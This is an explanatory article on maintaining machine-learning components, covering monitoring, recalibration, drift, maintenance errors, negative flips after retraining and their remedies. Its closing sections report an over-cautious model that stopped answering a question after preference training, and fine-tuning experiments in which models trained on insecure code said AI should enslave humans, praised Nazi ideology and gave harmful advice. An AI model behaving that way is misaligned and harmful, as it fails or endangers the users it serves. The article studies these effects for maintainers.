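# Human error and changed behaviour in the maintenance of machine-learning systems

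## What does maintaining a machine-learning component involve?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer fits a mathematical function to examples, instead of a programmer writing out the rules. A machine-learning component is one of these functions used inside a larger system, for example to mark suspicious areas on a mammogram or find the lane in a car's camera image. Once a component is in service, maintaining it involves checking its results, refitting the function to newer examples, adjusting its outputs and installing new versions. A maintainer is anyone who changes, recalibrates, repairs or redeploys the component in service, whether they work for the developer, a contractor or the organisation that uses it. A user is anyone who acts on the output, such as a radiologist, driver or plant operator.

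Maintenance keeps a component useful as the world around it changes. It can also change the component's behaviour unintentionally, and maintainers make mistakes that sometimes go unnoticed for years.

### The jobs on one model

*Klebsiella pneumoniae* is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and bloodstream infections, and some strains resist carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors reserve for serious cases. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a machine-learning screen for these strains. The laboratory puts a sample into a mass spectrometer, which measures the masses of the sample's molecules, and the model estimates from the resulting spectrum whether the strain is resistant. The developers have also written down how they will maintain the model.

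Monitoring means comparing the model's answers with confirmed resistance results. When these results arrive, a companion program recomputes four measures and raises an alert if any of them falls below its target. The targets are 0.55 for sensitivity (the share of resistant strains that the model catches), 0.90 for specificity (the share of non-resistant strains that it correctly passes), 0.85 for accuracy, and 0.50 for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which sums up right and wrong answers of both kinds in one number (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance). The developers took these values from the performance they observed in 2026, so an alert means that the model has become worse than it was then. The absence of an alert does not mean that the model is good, because at a sensitivity of 0.55 it misses 45 of every 100 resistant strains without triggering one.

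Monitoring and retraining both need labels, the correct answers that somebody attaches to past cases. Here the laboratory's own tests supply them. Elsewhere, labels come late or take a lot of work to produce. For a model that predicts death within six months, an example in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the labels take half a year to arrive. For models that find objects in images, a person draws a box around each object and names it, and a missing or badly placed box can damage performance, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

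The *Klebsiella* developers retrain their model every six months and immediately after an alert. Retraining means refitting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, usually on newer data. The developers add the newly confirmed strains to the training pool, search again for the best training settings and fit a new model. Fine-tuning is retraining that starts from the existing parameters.

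They also refit the calibrator, which is a separate job. Recalibration adjusts how a model's scores map to probabilities or decisions and leaves the rest of the model as it is. A model is well calibrated if about 20 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 20 per cent turn out positive. For models that predict death in intensive care, the researchers in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommend a method called Platt scaling, which has only two parameters:

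$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b s)}}$$

Here $s$ is the frozen model's score in log-odds, and $p$ is the corrected probability. The maintainer estimates $a$ and $b$ from past patients whose outcome is known; $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ would leave the probabilities unchanged. In that study the slope $b$ was between 2.78 and 3.53, because the raw probabilities were too close together. With a slope of 3 and $a = 0$, a raw probability of 0.60 becomes 0.77 and one of 0.40 becomes 0.23. This spreads the probabilities out without changing the order of the patients. The researchers expect the hospital's own data team to make the correction using 6 to 12 months of local admissions, without access to the model's internals, so the maintainer need not have helped build the model.

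The decision threshold is the score above which the system acts or raises a flag. It is a single number, but in breast screening, changing it can affect how many women go back for further tests. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* suggests re-estimating a hospital warning model's threshold at regular intervals from recent local cases, while monitoring the rates of false alarms and missed cases. The model's developers have not tested this idea prospectively.

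Some maintenance jobs don't touch the model. Sensor calibration adjusts the instrument that supplies the input, which is the mass spectrometer here and might be a camera in a car. A laboratory may also replace the instrument, update its software or change how staff prepare samples. Each of these is an upstream change, meaning one made outside the model that alters what the model receives. The *Klebsiella* developers do not expect a model they validated on one platform to transfer to another. In pathology, where models read scanned tissue slides, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends assessing the impact of every change in scanner, staining, workflow or software and, where necessary, validating the model again before it goes back into use.

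Redeployment puts the changed component into service. The *Klebsiella* developers redeploy a new model only if it matches or beats the current model's AUC on data from a recent period that they kept out of training. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen resistant strain above a randomly chosen non-resistant one. Two models can have the same AUC and disagree about many individual strains, so this condition excludes a model that ranks strains worse overall but does not show which strains the new one will get wrong. Other teams add a trial in the live system. In a silent trial, the model produces predictions that no user receives. In a canary test, a new version first serves a small part of the traffic. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* includes a canary test in its procedure for a phishing detector.

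If the new version performs poorly, maintainers can roll back to an earlier version of the model or its settings. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, imagines a transcription company whose model update goes badly wrong. The staff spend a long night restoring the previous version, then have to rerun many customers' transcriptions by hand. A rollback doesn't correct outputs that users have already received. To roll back, maintainers also need to know which version ran when, and the *Klebsiella* developers record the period each version's training data came from. Outside readers often lack that information, and *Bridging the gap* warns that the version a published study evaluated may differ from the one a hospital is running.

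### Drift

An untouched model's parameters stay the same while the conditions around it change, which engineers call drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, if a hospital adopts a better treatment, patients with the same blood pressure and test results die less often than the model predicts.

Hospital records show data drift. In the records used for *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning*, the average results for C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) rose significantly during the study, and doctors moved from some combinations of blood-pressure drugs to others. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists new patient groups, diseases, equipment, protocols and ways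 of acquiring data among the causes of deterioration. Several of these changes come from maintenance done by other people. For example, an engineer who installs a better scanner causes drift in the model's input data even when the installation is done well.

The damage this does varies. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* used several years of records from one department to simulate a model retrained every week and one never retrained. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without retraining. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without. The model that was never retrained therefore did worse, mostly in calibration, but it did not fail completely. A much-quoted finding by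 Vela and colleagues sounds more alarming, because 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they tested degraded over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites this figure but sensibly warns that it does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

Teams commonly retrain on a fixed schedule or when a drift measure crosses a limit. Neither trigger establishes that retraining is the right fix. According to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, maintainers should look for upstream errors before they consider retraining. For example, if a hospital changes its diagnostic codes, the software that feeds the model needs a small repair. A large shift in an input can also hardly matter if the model gives that input little weight. If the model itself has to change, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and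 precision management* recommends going in steps, from updating the intercept and slope (the $a$ and $b$ above) to partial and then full retraining.

Frequent retraining takes computing power and engineers' time and brings operational risk, as *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) notes. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), retraining too often can destabilise a model, while retraining too rarely lets its performance decay. The paper also warns that overall accuracy can hold steady while a system does badly for some ethnic groups. Maintainers who watch only overall accuracy will miss this. The usual practice, according to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, is to maintain one common model for the entire patient population.

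### Replacing a part and retraining a model

Engineers define maintenance as keeping an item in a state in which it can perform its intended functions, or restoring it to that state, according to Human Factors 101's *Human reliability in maintenance*. This definition fits the replacement of a worn bearing well. A drawing specifies the bearing's dimensions and tolerances, so a mechanic can fit a new one that meets them, and an inspector can check with a gauge whether it matches the original specification.

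Retraining fits the definition of maintenance badly because it produces a new function for which no drawing exists. According to the National Academies, each component in traditional design has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. Engineers have to assume that the function behaves smoothly between the examples, and some learning methods make that assumption hard to satisfy.

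Kästner compares software that computes tax deductions with software that transcribes audio. The description of the tax software refers to the section of the tax code that determines the right answer in every case. Everyone understands what transcription is, but no document specifies the right output for each recording. A maintainer therefore cannot show that a new transcription model is correct, only that it does well enough, on average, on some test data. The maintainer can compare it with the old model, but some of the old model's answers had become wrong, which is why the maintainer retrained it, and there is no way to know in advance which differences are improvements.

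This contrast has limits. Kästner himself points out that complete, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. Jobs on a machine-learning component also vary in how closely they resemble mechanical maintenance. Repairing a broken data feed restores a known state, much as fitting a new bearing does. Platt scaling changes two numbers whose effect is easy to plot. Retraining can change all the parameters at once, so the mechanical comparison does not hold for it.

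### Human error in maintenance

Long before machine learning, people who studied accidents had noticed that maintenance causes failures as well as preventing them. Much of their vocabulary comes from the psychologist James Reason. His *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) separates failures of execution from failures of planning. In slips and lapses, the plan is sound but the person fails to carry it out correctly, because of inattention in a slip or forgetting in a lapse. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. They may have applied a familiar rule where it did not fit, or reasoned from incomplete knowledge about a new problem. Violations are departures from procedure, usually deliberate. Reason regards errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation, so better instructions help with errors but may do little about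 violations.

*An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008), a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, gives examples of slips, lapses and mistakes from engineers' own accounts. The slip was by a helicopter engineer who wiped up some oil without thinking, and the engine intake sucked in the rag. The lapse was by a mechanic who fitted a locking pin to an aircraft's nose gear, went to help at another gate and forgot to remove the pin, so the crew could not retract the gear after take-off. The mistake was by a mechanic who had to ask a colleague how to service a component, used oil from a cart labelled as engine oil, and learned afterwards that it was the wrong oil. Violations include signing off a task before it is complete, which over 30 per cent of the licensed engineers in an Australian survey said they had done. A maintainer who retrains a model and forgets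 to refit the calibrator has had the same kind of lapse as the mechanic who forgot the pin.

Many such errors are latent, meaning that their effect appears only later, often under particular conditions. Hobbs's report attributes this partly to the nature of the work: a pilot's or an air traffic controller's error usually has an immediate effect or none, while passengers rely on a mechanic's work for months or years. Maintenance is also less closely observed than flying, and an engineer may struggle with a procedure at three in the morning in a remote hangar without the recorders and colleagues that monitor a pilot. Employers have tended to punish errors, which discourages people from reporting them. In a 1998 survey, over 60 per cent of Australian maintenance engineers said they had corrected a colleague's error without documenting it, to spare the colleague possible discipline. By the time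 an error is discovered, it may be difficult to establish how it happened.

The worst accident in the report shows how long a maintenance error can go unnoticed before it causes harm. In August 1985, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Tokyo to Osaka lost its rear pressure bulkhead, the wall that seals the pressurised cabin at the tail. The escaping air tore away most of the vertical stabiliser and the rudder and breached all four hydraulic systems. The crew tried to steer with the engines for about half an hour before the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 520 people. Years earlier, the tail had scraped the ground, and a repair team had replaced the lower half of the bulkhead. The instructions called for a single plate under three rows of rivets to join the new half to the old one. In one part, the team used two plates instead, which left a single row of rivets to carry the load. After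 the repair, the aircraft made more than 12,000 flights and went through six major inspections, each of which included a visual check of the bulkhead.

*Latent Failures in the Hangar* (Hobbs, 2004) notes that maintenance is easy to describe in physical terms, such as inspecting, removing and refitting, but that investigators must also recognise its invisible cognitive demands. Machine-learning maintenance offers even less to observe, since a task such as choosing a training set is almost entirely cognitive.

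### Unforeseen effects and faulty performance

The bulkhead repair was a task performed wrongly. The work departed from the instructions, and investigators could see the difference by comparing the two.

A maintainer can also carry out a task correctly and get an effect that nobody foresaw. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a small example. It uses nine years of data to compare a model that was left alone with one that was recalibrated periodically and one that was retrained on a rolling basis. Periodic recalibration lowered the average calibration error, as intended, but also made the error vary more from one period to the next, which the researchers call counterintuitive. The recalibration policy itself caused this, not a slip or a skipped step. Retraining can also have unforeseen effects on individual cases through negative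 flips, where the new model gets a case wrong that the old one got right.

A second person who checks the work against the procedure may catch a wrong file or a forgotten step. If the maintainer followed the procedure but it had a side effect, the second person will find nothing wrong. To detect the side effect, somebody has to test how the component now behaves on cases where it would show.

Users may not be able to tell the two apart, since they see only that the component worked better last month. Mistakes in Reason's sense are also close to the border, because the maintainer does what he or she planned to do. Whether the plan was a mistake depends on what a competent maintainer could have known at the time, and people judge this poorly once they know the result. *Safety in the operating theatre* (Reason, 2005) describes a study in which two groups of anaesthetists read the same cases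 with different endings. Those who read that the patient had come to harm consistently rated the care as substandard, while those who read a neutral ending rated the same care as adequate.

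## Why does retraining change behaviour that nobody meant to change?

A retrained model can be more accurate than its predecessor and still fail on cases the old one handled, because accuracy and AUC do not show which cases a model gets right.

### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose a maintainer runs an old model and its retrained successor on the same 10,000 cases. The old model gets 9,000 right and the new one 9,200. The new model gets 200 more cases right overall, but the two models may differ on many more than 200 cases. If the new model fails on 300 cases that the old one got right, it must have corrected 500 of the old model's 1,000 errors, since 9,000 − 300 + 500 = 9,200. The 300 new failures are called negative flips, and the 500 corrections are called positive flips.

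Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate, or NFR, as the share of all test cases that are negative flips:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}^{\,\text{old}}_i = y_i \ \text{ and } \ \hat{y}^{\,\text{new}}_i \neq y_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $y_i$ is the correct answer to case $i$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\text{old}}_i$ and $\hat{y}^{\,\text{new}}_i$ are the two models' answers. The term $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. In the example the NFR is 300/10,000, or 3 per cent, although accuracy rose by two percentage points. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate (5 − 3 = 2 here), so a maintainer who knows only the two accuracies cannot work out either rate.

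The new model makes 800 errors in all, so the NFR cannot exceed 8 per cent. If its errors were independent of the old model's, it would fail on 8 per cent of the 9,000 cases that the old model got right, which is 720. Yan and colleagues divide the actual number of flips by this expected number to get a relative NFR, here 300/720, or 42 per cent. The relative NFR allows a fairer comparison between updates of models with different accuracies.

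How much a flip matters depends on the case. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that in malware detection, a negative flip can be a harmless program that the new model blocks or a malicious one that it lets through. The NFR counts both the same. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* that teams can measure the NFR on a collection of critical cases instead of a general test set. The rate also depends on how good the old model was, since a model that always failed at some task has no correct answers there to lose.

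### Many models fit the same data equally well

Training a neural network usually starts from random parameter values. The training program goes through the examples in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the average error. A large network can reach nearly the same average error with many different sets of parameters, and the random start and the order of the batches affect which one it reaches. Angioni and colleagues explain that this procedure reduces the probability of error over all cases but does not constrain any particular case.

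Yan and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used to test image classifiers. They compared two copies of a network called ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting values. Both had an accuracy of 78.3 per cent, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the 50,000 validation images. If half of these differences are negative flips, as the researchers assume, replacing one copy with the other gives an NFR of 5.2 per cent, or about 2,600 images.

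The two copies were still far from independent. Training a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice gave error rates of 30.24 and 30.29 per cent and an NFR of 6.44 per cent, so about four fifths of the second network's errors were on images that the first had also got wrong. Some images are hard for any network of this kind, and chance seems to decide many of the other errors.

Xie and colleagues found the same in language. They took BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned it on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. On one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the old and new models had the same average accuracy, 86.03 per cent, and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The NFR was 4.17 per cent. That is only around 17 of the roughly 400 sentence pairs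 in the test set, but Xie and colleagues found a similar rate when they trained 20 old and 20 new models with different seeds and compared all 400 combinations. The NFR averaged 4.30 per cent, with a spread of 1.53 points either way, so a maintainer who used another seed could have broken noticeably more or fewer cases.

A model can also lose an entire skill when the overall NFR is only a few per cent. Xie and colleagues updated a BERT model to a larger version and tested both with CheckList, a tool that fills in templates to produce many sentences that test one ability. Each test had 500 cases. In one test of recognising the same statement in the active and the passive voice, the old model had an error rate of 0.1 per cent, while the new one failed on 90.0 per cent. In another, which replaced an adjective with a synonym, the old model made no errors and the new one flipped on 42.3 per cent.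 Models tended to pass or fail nearly all of a test, and models trained with different seeds failed different tests. Template sentences closely resemble each other, which makes this pattern more likely than it would be with ordinary text. Even so, a few dozen flips in a general test set might all come from one kind of sentence, and a maintainer would have to read them to find out.

Yan and colleagues tested whether an estimate of the model's uncertainty could predict which images would flip. The images that flipped did have relatively high uncertainty, but so did many that didn't, so the measure could not separate the two groups.

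### One change spreads through shared parameters

In a program with hand-written rules, a programmer can often change the rule for one kind of case and leave the others alone. A learned model uses the same parameters for many kinds of case, so a change that improves its handling of one can also change how the model handles the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls this the CACE principle, short for "changing anything changes everything", and applies it to a model's inputs, training settings and data selection.

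Suppose a hospital's model flags a possible infection when a patient's score reaches 1.0, and it adds 1.0 for a fever and 0.5 for a fast pulse. A maintainer adds the white-cell count as a new input and retrains the model. Fever and a raised white-cell count often occur together, so retraining divides between them the weight that fever used to carry alone, even though the maintainer did not touch the fever input. The new model adds 0.6 for a fever, 0.5 for a fast pulse and 0.6 for raised white cells. An infected patient whose only sign is a fever now scores 0.6 instead of 1.0, so the model no longer flags the infection. Another infected patient, with a fast pulse and raised white cells but no fever, goes from 0.5 to 1.1 and is now flagged, which is a positive flip.

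In this model, anyone can read the changed weight off the list. A neural network has millions of parameters or more, and most of them contribute to many answers at once, so a maintainer can see that they have changed but usually can't tell what the change will do. The principle is a warning about where effects can appear, not a prediction of their size. In the experiments above, the great majority of answers stayed the same.

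### New data, new architectures and new classes

Maintainers usually retrain because they have new data, a better network design or new categories for the model to recognise, rather than just to get a different random start. Yan and colleagues tested these changes on ImageNet, with no special measures against flips.

| What changed | Old error rate | New error rate | NFR | Relative NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
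| Only the random start | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 | 30.48 |
| A larger network | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 | 27.12 |
| Twice as many training images per class | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 | 19.47 |
| A larger network and more training images | 35.34 | 23.81 | 3.56 | 23.14 |
| 500 further classes (tested on the original 500) | 19.30 | 23.65 | 8.05 | 41.90 |

A better model makes fewer errors of any kind, so improvement lowers the NFR, but not close to zero. The larger network cut the error rate by 4.39 points. It corrected errors on 9.28 per cent of the images and introduced new errors on 4.89 per cent, or about one for every two corrected. Even an update from AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network, to ResNet-152 left an NFR of 3 per cent.

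Xie and colleagues found a less favourable ratio of corrections to new errors when they replaced BERT with its larger version on a task of spotting duplicate questions. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points and the NFR was 2.82 per cent, which is roughly 1,300 corrections and 1,100 new errors in a test set of about 40,000 question pairs. Changing the design or the pre-training method (the general training on text before fine-tuning) often caused more new errors than changing the size or seed. The highest NFR in their main comparison, 10.74 per cent, came from switching to ALBERT, a more compact design, on a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Accuracy also fell by 6.33 points in that case, so ordinary testing would have exposed the problem.

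New data is the most common reason for an update, according to Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. In one of their tests, they simulated an update of a virtual assistant that sorts requests into 60 categories. The old model had 1,000 training examples, and the new one had those plus 500 more drawn at random from the same collection, so no drift was involved. Accuracy rose from 81.8 to 83.4 per cent, but about 132 of the 4,000 test requests went from right to wrong, an NFR of 3.3 per cent. In service, the new data may also differ from the old, sometimes because the old model's output influenced it.

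Starting from the old model's parameters helps somewhat. When Schumann and colleagues fine-tuned the old model on the enlarged data, instead of the general-purpose language model it was made from, the NFR fell from 3.3 to 2.8 per cent. On a set of banking requests, it fell from 3.0 to 1.6 per cent. The distance between the old and new parameters was a third of what it was when they started from the general-purpose model.

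Adding classes is harder, because it changes the question the model has to answer. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain this with the decision margin. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class:

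$$\gamma = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

If a model scores a photograph of a cat 5 for "cat" and 3 for the runner-up, the margin is 2, and small changes in training will not alter the answer. Every added class is another possible runner-up, and training has to fit more classes into the same space, so the margins shrink. In a small demonstration with ten classes, researchers added "dog" to a model already trained to recognise "cat", and the new class interfered with the old one because the two look alike.

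Updates can also reintroduce security weaknesses. Angioni and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model fail. They updated image classifiers to versions that resisted more of these attacks overall, but found that the new versions failed on some attacks the old ones had withstood. A security team that looks only at the overall rate of resistance would record such an update as an improvement.

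### Training the new model to keep correct answers

Since ordinary training does not mention the old model at all, one remedy is to add it to the training objective. Knowledge distillation trains a new model to reproduce another model's scores as well as the correct labels. Used plainly, it also reproduces the old model's errors. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed focal distillation, which gives extra weight to the examples that the old model got right. It adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

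$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}^{\,\text{old}}_i = y_i\right)\right] \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert z^{\text{new}}_i - z^{\text{old}}_i \right\rVert^2$$

The last factor measures how far the new model's logits are from the old model's on example $i$. Its weight is $\alpha + \beta$ if the old model got that example right and $\alpha$ otherwise.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the NFR between two ResNet-18 networks fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47. Plain distillation ($\beta = 0$) reduced the NFR to 3.90. Copying the old model only where it was right ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$) reduced it only to 5.25 because, according to the researchers, the new model can't learn to behave like the old one from a selection of its answers. Setting $\beta$ to 20 gave an NFR of 6.94 and an error rate of 33.55, both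 worse than without distillation.

Yan and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, which is true of most of their tests but not all. A new model that improves more on the old one has more accuracy to lose by imitating it. When the update combined a larger network with more training images, focal distillation reduced the NFR from 3.56 to 2.44 per cent but raised the new model's error rate from 23.81 to 27.90 per cent. That is about 110 fewer negative flips and about 410 more total errors per 10,000 images. A maintainer would accept this only if breaking a working case were several times as bad as leaving an old error in place.

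In the language experiments, distillation cut the NFR by about a third on average, and average accuracy went up. But Xie and colleagues' results for single tasks vary. On one of the largest, judging whether one sentence follows from another, distillation raised the NFR from 3.56 to 4.32 per cent in the comparison where only the seed changed. The CheckList results vary more. With one seed, distillation reduced the flips in the active and passive test described above from 90.0 to 0.7 per cent but increased those in a related test from 9.3 to 65.2 per cent. Averaged over five seeds, it reduced flips in most tests, but a maintainer installs only one model, and its results may differ from the average.

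An ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained models. The models' individual quirks partly cancel out, so two ensembles give the same answer more often than two single models do. Yan and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 ResNet-18 networks for the old version and another 16 for the new one. The NFR was 1.70 per cent, lower than with focal distillation, and the error rate was about 26 per cent instead of 30. Adding more networks soon stopped improving the accuracy but continued to reduce the flips. All 16 networks have to process every image, which the researchers consider impractical for large services. The full benefit also requires the old version to be an ensemble.

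Xie and colleagues tried to get some of this benefit from a single model. They trained 20 candidates, counted how often each disagreed harmfully with the other 19, and kept the most typical one. Its average NFR against the old models was 2.79 per cent, compared with 4.30 for an arbitrary candidate and 3.08 for an ensemble. Training 20 candidates takes a lot of computation, but the chosen model runs no slower than any other. For an update to the larger BERT, this method worked less well than an ensemble.

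Schumann and colleagues' method changes the new model after training has finished. They fine-tune the old model on the enlarged data and then mix the two sets of parameters:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

If a parameter was 0.8 in the old model and is 0.4 in the new one, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives 0.5. At $\alpha = 1$ the result is the old model, with no flips and no improvement. On the virtual-assistant data, a suitable $\alpha$ reduced the NFR from 3.3 per cent with ordinary retraining to 1.4 per cent and kept accuracy at 83.4 per cent. Distillation did about as well there, with an NFR of 1.5 per cent. The main advantage of interpolation is that it needs no extra memory or training time, and the result runs as fast as a single model. A maintainer who gets complaints about broken requests can also choose a larger $\alpha$ and mix the models again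 in moments, whereas distillation needs a new training run for each setting.

Interpolation only works if the two models are close enough for the points between them to be good models too. In Schumann and colleagues' measurements, points between the old model and one trained afresh had low accuracy. The method therefore suits fine-tuning and is of no use when the architecture changes. It also has trouble with new classes, because the old model was not trained on them and mixing in its parameters weakens what the new model has learned. When the virtual assistant went from 47 categories to 60, interpolation reduced the NFR from 3.2 to 1.4 per cent, but accuracy was 83.2 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for ordinary retraining. Interpolation brought no benefit when a news classifier went from three topics to four, with an NFR of 3.6 per cent compared with 3.5 per cent for ordinary retraining.

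Ricci and colleagues designed their method for this situation. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the logits of the new classes. The model then has to score an old class higher to predict it, so it learns to separate the old classes from the new ones by a wider margin. That margin remains when the researchers remove the bonus for actual use. The bonus has the opposite effect on the new classes, because the model can predict them correctly in training without having learned them well. To compensate, the researchers also train a reference model on all the classes in the ordinary way, and use focal distillation from both it and the old model.

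They tested this on ImageNet with 500 old and 500 new classes. The NFR was 9.15 per cent with ordinary retraining, about 8 with focal distillation and 6.09 with the new method. The new method's overall error rate was 32.76 per cent, against 32.88 for ordinary retraining. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the NFR fell from 14.04 to 9.26 per cent. The method therefore prevented about a third of the flips without reducing overall accuracy. The bonus alone reduced the NFR to 7.71 per cent but raised the overall error rate to 34.13, which is why the reference model is necessary. Training that model is an extra step, and the size of the bonus needs adjusting for each dataset (4 worked well for CIFAR-100, and the researchers used 1.5 for ImageNet).

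### Regression after preference training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Developers usually finish by training them on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In one approach, a separate reward model learns to predict these preferences, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Another approach, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains the language model directly on the pairs.

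In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for negative flips after preference training. Many questions have no single correct answer, so they counted a flip when a judge rated the model's new answer below its earlier one. The judges were reward models and two large language models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on a general set of preferences, the reward model found a flip on 55.9 per cent of the questions, GPT-4 Turbo on 39.9 per cent and Llama 3 on 24.1 per cent.

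These rates are much higher than those for image classifiers, but they measure something different. Two answers of about equal quality may get different ratings, so part of the total is probably noise. The judges also gave opposite results on whether the training had helped. The reward model scored more answers as worse than better after training (55.9 against 39.9 per cent), while Llama 3 rated the new answer above the old one more often than below it (37.6 against 24.1 per cent). A maintainer who relies on one automatic judge could approve or reject the same update depending on which judge it is.

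Tests with definite answers give firmer evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 39.87 per cent before preference training and 5.45 per cent after DPO. The same update raised its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 47.02 to 63.90. Its average over six such tests fell only from 60.47 to 58.58, so the average barely reflected the loss of most of its ability to do arithmetic problems. PPO lowered the GSM8K score less, to 34.57. Zhu and colleagues also describe a model that became too cautious and no longer directly answered a question about the toughest questions in the world, which it had answered well before.

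Their remedy, FlipGuard, is a form of focal distillation. During DPO, it checks whether the model has become less likely than its predecessor to produce the preferred answer, and if so adds a penalty to raise that probability. During PPO, it compares the reward scores of the two models' answers and trains the new model towards the old model's answer where the old answer scores higher. With DPO, FlipGuard raised the GSM8K score from 5.45 to 24.72, still well below the original 39.87. It reduced flips in most of the comparisons, and in many of them the new model also won more often. However, it made some results worse. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, adding FlipGuard to DPO reduced flips from 32.2 to 28.3 per cent but also reduced improvements from 50.0 to 44.1 per cent.

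### Fine-tuning on one task can change answers on others

In FlipGuard's experiments, the developers wanted to change the model's answers in general, and some of the changes were bad. Fine-tuning often has a narrower purpose, such as teaching a model one company's style of code, but its effects can extend beyond that subject, which a maintainer might not expect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2025, that showed this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer in the training data was code that contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. The code in one answer copies a file and then gives every user of the computer permission to change it.

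The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. When the researchers asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes answered that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave harmful and illegal advice. On questions that the researchers chose because they bring out this behaviour, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they conflicted with how the developers wanted the model to behave. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50 per cent, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Because the questions were selected, these rates do not estimate how often a user would encounter the behaviour.

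In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also did not change in this way when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. Since the insecure code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. On this account, the training made the model more like an assistant that harms its users in general, because that was one way to fit the data. This is still a hypothesis, and they say that substantial gaps remain in the explanation.

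They also looked for a point where a maintainer could stop training and keep only the intended change, testing an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 steps. From about step 40, the probability of misaligned answers rose steadily in the models trained on insecure code but not in those trained on secure code. The models were still improving at the coding task at that point, so stopping early would not have cleanly separated the intended change from the misalignment. The misalignment also appeared in a version of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, which counts against the idea that it depends on a developer's particular safety training.

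Betley and colleagues cite experiments by other groups in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations produced misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. A study that used incorrect answers written by people is perhaps more relevant to maintenance, because such errors could get into a real training set by accident. It also found broad misalignment, but mostly together with incoherent answers, which a maintainer would be more likely to notice. In most of these experiments the whole dataset was harmful, whereas a maintainer's dataset would more plausibly contain a few bad examples among many good ones. The results show that a narrow change can spread, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

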